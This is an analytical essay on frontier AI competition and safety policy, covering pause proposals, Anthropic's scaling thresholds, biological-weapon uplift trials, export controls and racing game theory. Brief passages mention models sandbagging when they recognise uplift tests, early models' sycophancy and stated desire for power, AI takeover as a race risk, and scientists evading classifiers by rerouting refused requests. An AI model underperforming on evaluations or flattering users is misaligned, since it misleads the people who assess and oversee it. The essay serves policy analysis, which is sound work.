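This defense works better for 2022 than for 2024. ChatGPT set off the public race, which Anthropic had tried to avoid doing. By the time of Claude 3, the company was setting the standard that rivals had to beat. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "in business that a safer technology makes more money", and that his response to competition was "Bring it on." This doesn't show how much sooner rivals released their next models because of Claude, and the effect could have been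 small. But as Amodei concedes, the lead that gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals also speeds up the field.

### The call for a six-month pause

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), drew more than 31,000 signatures. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments would impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

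No lab paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the labs, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

In September 2026, while arguing for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have gained little from the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

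The comparison is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in 2023. *Core views* reported that existing models already showed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and stated a desire for power, and Anthropic had kept Claude off the market partly to do safety research with it. The comparison is easier to defend if Amodei means only that those models couldn't show how a capable, deceptive agent would behave.

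The letter's organizers hoped mainly that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely, as they explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). They believed the labs wanted to pause but felt unable to do so alone. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. In the letter, they also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI. Lawyers and officials could have worked on all of these without a more capable model to study.

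Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case at the time in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected a pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, but valued it for the precedent it would set and the groundwork it would lay for later cooperation. Amodei's 2026 plan depends on outside evaluators and coordination among companies and governments, which take years to set up, so an earlier start would probably have helped.

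The organizers admitted that a six-month pause would not have been enough. Pausing over models that did little harm might also have made later warnings less convincing. Even in 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that he couldn't credibly tell officials there was "a clear and present danger".

### Google's resources and Sutskever's straight shot

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also declined to sign the letter, believing that a pause by itself would achieve little. His company had a different way of handling commercial pressure, because it could use the profits of Google's search and advertising business to spend years on scientific problems without having to sell a chatbot. Careful researchers who work inside a rich company also don't add a new competitor, and in the early models of AI races, fewer competitors usually means less danger.

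The weakness of this plan is that the parent company has a business to protect. Google's wealth allowed it to wait only while no competitor was pressing it to move faster. It had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT but had not released them to the public. Once ChatGPT appeared to threaten its search business, Google rushed out a rival called Bard, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab to speed up its work.

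Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left the company and in June 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two partners. SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Having no products would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) observed that the founders hadn't made clear how they would pay the bills or earn a return for investors.

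SSI intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Because it had no public model or published research, outsiders could not check whether it was doing so, and rivals had little to copy. SSI therefore gave up most of the influence that Anthropic hoped to gain.

Sutskever became less sure of the plan. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race", but he put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Patel added that engineers had made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer largely by correcting failures that appeared in use. A company that releases nothing learns much less this way.

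SSI found it easier to do without customers than without investors' money. Sutskever told Patel that the $3 billion SSI had raised went further than it seemed, because rivals spend much of their computing power on serving users. But Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that in July 2026 SSI took a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. The next month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described investors as pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product, and one of them said a first model was days away. By November 26, SSI had still released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026).

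## From 2023: capability thresholds and the risk of biological weapons

The pause letter of March 2023 would have stopped training for six months whether or not the next models turned out to be dangerous. That September, Anthropic published a policy under which it would keep building until its tests showed that a model was close to a specified dangerous ability, then stop until it had matching safeguards. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. Anthropic modeled the policy on work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities.

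Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. It sometimes gave out information about biological weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would cross the capability threshold for ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

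Before training an ASL-3 model any further, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists probably couldn't steal them. Before deploying it, the company had to show that world-class experts couldn't get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards in place, even after dozens of hours of trying on each subject. Anthropic promised to pause training if the security wasn't ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

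A model can gain an ability between tests, so the policy included a margin. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and set the warning threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point is 600 units, the warning threshold should be 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next one comes at 396, which is past the warning threshold but still well short of 600.

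Anthropic couldn't measure abilities that precisely. In October 2024, it admitted on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had not designed its tests in one field to give the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal, but it had written, run and interpreted the tests itself. Even so, an if-then promise has an advantage in a race. The company makes it before knowing how hard it will be to keep, and staff who want to release the next model then have a reason to get the safeguards finished.

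### Why biological weapons became the test case

Anthropic chose biological weapons as its "first area of effort". A disease that spreads from person to person can do most of its damage without further help from the attacker, so a small group could cause harm on a scale that otherwise takes an army. Defense is also slow. A software company can often fix a security flaw within days, but even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took most of a year to reach the public. People are protected partly because very few of those who would want to start an epidemic know how. A model that can tutor them and correct their mistakes could weaken that protection.

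The risk is also relatively easy to test. Researchers can give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. They call the difference uplift. Testing for loss of control is harder, because a deceptive model may hide what it can do.

### Coordinated pausing

An if-then promise by one company does nothing about its rivals, whose models may be just as dangerous. Eleven days after the RSP took effect, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed test at one developer should stop work at all of them. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

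1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other frontier developers, who pause work on their own similar models.
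4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways for developers to coordinate a pause. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all hire the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it. Alaga and Schuett wanted a legal requirement eventually but thought a shared auditor was the most promising compromise. An auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could pass on warnings without the companies having to talk to each other, which might lower the risk of breaking antitrust law.

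Under the scheme, a developer that finds something alarming has less reason to bury it than if it were acting alone, because its rivals must stop too. But a company that has fallen behind could abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up, and a leader could trigger one to hold others back. Alaga and Schuett also left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as similar, and most disputes would be about these two questions.

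Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to limit China's supply of chips. They also expected Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models because those companies feared the Communist Party's reaction, but this reason is less convincing now. The scheme depends on developers being able to restrict access to models already in use, so Alaga and Schuett asked participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

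### Thresholds that developers could not rule out

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It acted alone, and the model had not clearly failed a test. The model's system card, the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%. All participants made critical errors.

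Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was under the lower figure, but the company considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. The trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect scores would have meant an uplift of only 4. The groups were also too small for the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 to mean much.

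Other results were mixed. Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though it made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

Anthropic turned the safeguards on without deciding whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this takes longer to determine as a model approaches a threshold, and that the company wanted to start improving the protections early. The main protection is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. It began limiting how fast data can leave its systems,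 so that a thief would need longer to copy a model's weights and would be easier to catch.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and it too described the step as a precaution.

Both companies added safeguards once their tests could no longer show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. This is sensible when a false negative could lead to thousands of deaths. It was also much easier than what the RSP was written for, a case in which a model is dangerous, the safeguards aren't ready and the company has to stop. Anthropic had its safeguards ready and released Opus 4.

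### Do models help novices?

A better plan on paper may not help much in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

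On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI giving no help or doubling the chance of success, but they make a fivefold increase very unlikely for those users and models. The models often got technical details wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

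Results from computer-based tests look very different. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials involving human participants, gives the sample in Zhang's study as 57 novices. It also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence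 of any.

The simplest way to reconcile these results is that models had become very good at the parts of biology that people can do at a desk, while beginners were still limited by their skill at laboratory work. This is reassuring about beginners in 2025, but less so about people with laboratory experience or beginners who have become more skilled at using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should measure uplift separately for each kind of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information, while an organized group can divide the work and act on better information. A state program may gain less relative to its already high capability, but its specialists and advanced equipment could make a modest improvement matter more.

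Uplift in a laboratory is also several steps away from an attack, which requires someone with a motive, materials and enough luck to avoid being caught. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the 153-person trial found a stronger result, a fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

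### The evidence in 2026

By late 2026, the models in the large laboratory trial were more than a year old. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models scored around 52% on a hard virology test where experts average about 22%. It also cites the system card for Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic kept from the general public. Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological design exercise. Anthropic called this an early sign of its next capability threshold, necessary but not sufficient for reaching it. The evidence on uplift was less dramatic. One 2026 model kept its "High" rating even though its developer described the biological uplift as "modest". Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and may underperform when they recognize an uplift trial, so a low score is weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be.

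Concern has spread from AI helping novices to AI helping experts as well. The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and another for helping expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. In September 2026 the company said that 2025 models such as Opus 4 had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this with certainty about its current models.

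That statement comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could also serve weapons programs. All five involved people who had evaded the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

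The cases are more informative about safeguards than about intentions:

- In one, a platform served dozens of life scientists, including virologists with links to military institutions. When Claude refused to help with research that could make a virus more dangerous, the platform sent the requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
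- In another, the classifiers blocked a researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for work on a potential pandemic virus. The researcher turned to its weakest ones, and by Anthropic's estimate got mostly clerical help.
- A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifiers let it through.
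- The last two involved toxins with possible medical uses. The classifiers mostly let this work proceed, by design, because their purpose was to keep novices away from known weapons.

These users were working scientists backed by institutions, whereas nearly all the controlled trials have measured beginners. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot distinguish good purposes from bad ones in advanced biology, and that the strongest abilities can be offered safely only to verified users. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work and that rivals' are looser, but it also includes failures that the company had no obvious commercial reason to publish.

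### How much time does one developer's caution buy?

A safeguard on Claude stops only attackers who can't get equally good help elsewhere. The scientists on the platform that rerouted refused requests could immediately use a competitor's model for at least some of their questions. For everyone else, the safeguard's value depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up with Claude, because their own safeguards offer little protection. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that someone with a model's weights could almost certainly train away its refusals for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

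As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public models and further behind the models that leading developers had not released publicly. This is a rough estimate for general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. Developers reduce the lag by training their models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic reported in September that it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs to do this with Claude without permission, though such campaigns usually target skills like coding, reasoning and agentic work.

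An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the lag matters. Suppose a new level of ability, once attackers can use it freely, adds a 0.5% chance of a major biological attack each month. One developer reaches that level first and guards its model perfectly, and an unguarded equivalent appears after either 4 or 12 months. Suppose also that governments and companies could, within 10 months of the warning, put defenses in place that cut the added risk by four-fifths, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks earlier. Adding up the monthly chances over two years gives these totals:

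| | Nobody builds defenses | Defenses in place after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| First model has no safeguards | 12% | 6.4% |
| Safeguards, 4-month lag | 10% | 4.4% |
| Safeguards, 12-month lag | 6% | 1.2% |

If nobody builds defenses, a 4-month lag removes a sixth of the risk over the two years, and once the lag ends the monthly risk is the same as if the developer had taken no precautions. If defenses are being built, the same lag removes almost a third of the risk, and a 12-month lag removes about four-fifths, because the defenses are ready before the unguarded model arrives. Caution therefore reduces risk most when the developer also tells defenders about dangerous results early and they use the extra time to prepare.

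In a footnote to its 2023 RSP, Anthropic rejected the argument, tempting to developers, that once an unguarded model exists, one more makes little difference. To avoid a race to the bottom, it left other companies' language models out of its comparison with existing sources of help. Its 2025 trial accordingly used tools available in 2023 as the baseline.

Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, used a different baseline in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its new model, Beam, gave a novice more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Reflection used the result, which was not statistically significant, as one input in judging how much risk releasing Beam would add. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release changes. But if every developer compares its model with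 the most dangerous one already available, each can add a little risk that it finds acceptable and raise the baseline for the next.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as weapon makers, so any classifier strict enough to stop weapon makers will sometimes block researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its classifiers would produce false positives and moderately increase the computing needed to run the model. The first version covered a narrow range of material. By 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards restricted a wide range of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, which presumably hindered scientists more.

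Exemptions for vetted users reduce this burden. In 2025 Anthropic offered them to organizations it already had a relationship with, provided they could show that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules. A large drug company can pass such a check more easily than a new laboratory or a scientist working alone. Anthropic also wants to retain some data to detect misuse, which may deter researchers with confidential work. Users who find this too much trouble can switch to a less careful developer, so the more careful one loses revenue in addition to bearing the computing costs of its safeguards.

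A common legal standard would reduce that penalty. In June 2026, Amodei predicted that biological risks might soon follow the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models in four areas, including biological weapons, and for government power to block or reverse a release. Such a law in the United States would stop domestic rivals from winning customers by skipping safeguards, but it could not recall a foreign model that people had already downloaded.

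## From 2024: authoritarian rivals, democratic governments and military use

American law cannot bind a developer in China, which leaves a gap in the defenses against misuse. Some people think this limit also turns the danger of state use into a reason against caution, because a democracy that slows down alone could give an authoritarian rival the means to dominate it.

### From an entente to a coalition

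Amodei made this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, so he thought democracies would have to secure that outcome themselves. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would take a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily. It would do this by protecting its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this offer than by competing.

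The case for this strategy depends on two claims about power. The first is that AI may determine who wins wars. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to planning military strategy, making drones and researching weapons. He thinks a nation just three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

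The second claim is that AI may make repression permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI may let regimes do without human enforcers. If so, a regime could survive even if its police and soldiers stopped being loyal, and nobody could count on it eventually falling.

If both claims are right, democracies that slowed down alone would take a risk they might never be able to undo. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world slowed down.

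His June 2026 plan turned the entente into a fuller coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to outsiders, and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses. They would also coordinate their safety rules, cushion job losses, and adopt legal safeguards against using AI for repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies and admit any country that met its standards. These conditions improve on the 2024 version, which included much less about how members should behave. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so it's unclear who could make the United States comply.

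The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, their governance must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes a United Nations verification process with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This process would have wider legitimacy, but China and the United States would both have to accept its decisions.

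### How export controls could buy time

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are a convenient target for export controls because developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies, nearly all in democracies, can make the best ones. The controls also slow a rival without requiring its agreement.

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would skip prudent tests and governments would avoid passing safety rules for fear of falling behind. In May 2026, it thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the controls and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers).

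The 2013 racing model, in which safety depends on the leader's lead and the runner-up's enmity, supports part of this reasoning. With enmity at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lets the leader raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also raise the rival's enmity to 0.75, the safety level drops back to 0.4.

Developers who are ahead can use their lead to work more carefully only if they let it shrink. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans make six months' worth of progress, the Chinese make 12, and the lead shrinks to six months.

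That calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. The more China relies on the second kind, the more an American slowdown would slow it too. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively fixable.

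### How large is the American lead?

The US lead over China in computing power is very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's biggest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. They put the site's working capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

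China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Overall, Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

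But Chinese developers can also use foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that in 2026 China had access to the equivalent of a million H100s through foreign cloud services, about 12 times the capacity at Horinger. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. How long the lead lasts therefore depends heavily on what the United States and its allies choose to sell and rent.

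The lead in models is much smaller. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar figure. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. These figures are compatible, because gaining a few points on a test can take months. A lead of several months is still well short of what Anthropic hoped for, and is often less time than Congress takes to pass a law.

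### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against every country's interest, including the likely winner's. By their definition, a country races when its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI before anyone else. It then avoids anything that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

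They first argue that racing increases five kinds of catastrophic risk:

- A misaligned AI could take over.
- Someone with an obedient AI could seize power.
- A country that expected to lose the race could start a war to prevent it.
- Repeated disruptions could wear institutions down until they collapsed.
- People could hand power to AI systems bit by bit until they were no longer in control.

Alignment research directly addresses only the first. The others also need treaties, laws and stronger institutions, which take time to build however fast AI advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could make it easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines. Nuclear powers that feared losing their ability to retaliate would have more reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

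Racing also makes safety research less useful. Developers use much of this research to judge when their models are becoming too dangerous, which helps only if they can stop. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

They also argue that winning the race may bring less advantage than it seems. A country might need AI many generations ahead of its rivals' to dominate them, and a lead that large is hard to keep when rivals can steal model weights, distill models or sabotage data centers. Recursive self-improvement could create a large lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

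Finally, racing may provoke the rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI in 2025. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, likewise told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, an American race justified by Chinese competition could itself cause that competition.

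### Four versions of the payoffs

To show how their arguments change the choice, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give four payoff matrices for two rivals. Each row below gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Version | Both hold back | You race alone | Both race | You hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the added dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
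| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the second, the outcome is worse if both sides race, but neither has a reason to stop.

In the third, they write, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both yield 3, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race.

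Only the fourth version changes the advice. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so holding back is better when q is above one-third.

The threshold depends on the exact payoffs, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only their order matters. If holding back alone leads to permanent domination and is worth −5, holding back is better only if the rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. If instead a mutual race is worth −5 because it probably ends in extinction, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Much of the disagreement about China is over which of these outcomes is worse and how likely each is.

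The rise from 3 to 5 in the final version depends on the assumption that cooperation and deterrence can work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that states could enforce an agreement by monitoring the large data centers that frontier training requires and punishing violations with sanctions, but they don't estimate how likely such an agreement is. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, because a failed threat could lead to missile strikes on data centers.

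### Can a country keep its lead without racing?

The argument against racing has less force against what Amodei now proposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list him among the advocates of racing, citing his 2024 essay. Since September 2026, however, he has wanted American companies to slow down while the United States keeps its lead. This proposal fits only half of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing, because it slows the rival but also accepts limits at home.

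In the matrices, a safe lead would raise a country's payoff for holding back alone. If export controls raised that payoff from 0 to 1 in the final version, holding back would never be worse than racing, even against a rival certain to race. This is the best argument for combining controls with caution. It fails if the controls don't preserve the lead, or if they make the rival much less willing to cooperate.

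Anthropic expects the opposite effect on cooperation, arguing that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Claude Mythos to a Gatling gun and described China as "still sharpening our swords". Someone who sees the gap that way might want a deal, but might also want to catch up as fast as possible.

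Another reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that a rival can do great harm without dominating the world. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. China can also be dangerous without aiming for AGI. According to Anthropic, China's army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and its security agencies have used AI for surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. These are good reasons to keep a lead, but they justify less risk than the threat of permanent domination would, because a country can recover from a temporary disadvantage.

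### Views from China

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center in Shanghai, agrees with Amodei that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. But it draws a different conclusion, that a pause led by companies would fail without enforcement by states and could become another instrument of geopolitical competition. The paper is also doubtful that anyone could verify a pause, because developers can train models covertly in private data centers and the American military is moving more AI onto classified networks.

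They don't regard Anthropic as a neutral advocate for safety, noting that it called for a coordinated slowdown three days after filing to go public and that it works closely with American intelligence agencies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was more hopeful, arguing in a February 2025 commentary that the two countries can keep AI under control as long as they work together. None of these writers can speak for China's leaders, whose intentions matter most in the matrices and are hardest to observe.

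### Limits on democratic governments and companies

The tools that would protect a democracy from its rivals could also be used against its own citizens. Amodei's coalition would build large numbers of AI-powered drones, and he warns that a fully automated drone army might carry out illegal orders that trained soldiers would refuse. An AI could also combine information already for sale into a detailed picture of every citizen's private life.

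In June 2026 he proposed four legal limits:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or a legal review panel might control an off switch.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, in law enforcement or otherwise.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies and analyzing it in bulk.
- Anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

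These are sensible places to start because most of them constrain what the government does, whichever company supplies the model. The off switch is harder to make reliable, because judges can use it only if they learn of an illegal order in time and the weapon's operators haven't disabled it.

Amodei also worries about companies like his own, and cites the East India Company, which came to act like a state. He doesn't think governments or companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, so each needs checks. His example of a check from inside a company is Anthropic's trust, which elects part of its board. But companies design such checks for themselves, so outsiders still have reason to want legal ones.

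### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's work with the American military tested these ideas. In July 2025 the company won a Defense Department contract that made Claude the first frontier model authorized on the government's classified networks. Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the contract came up for renewal in early 2026, the department asked Anthropic to remove both restrictions, and the company refused.

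On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign competitors. Anthropic sued, saying the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

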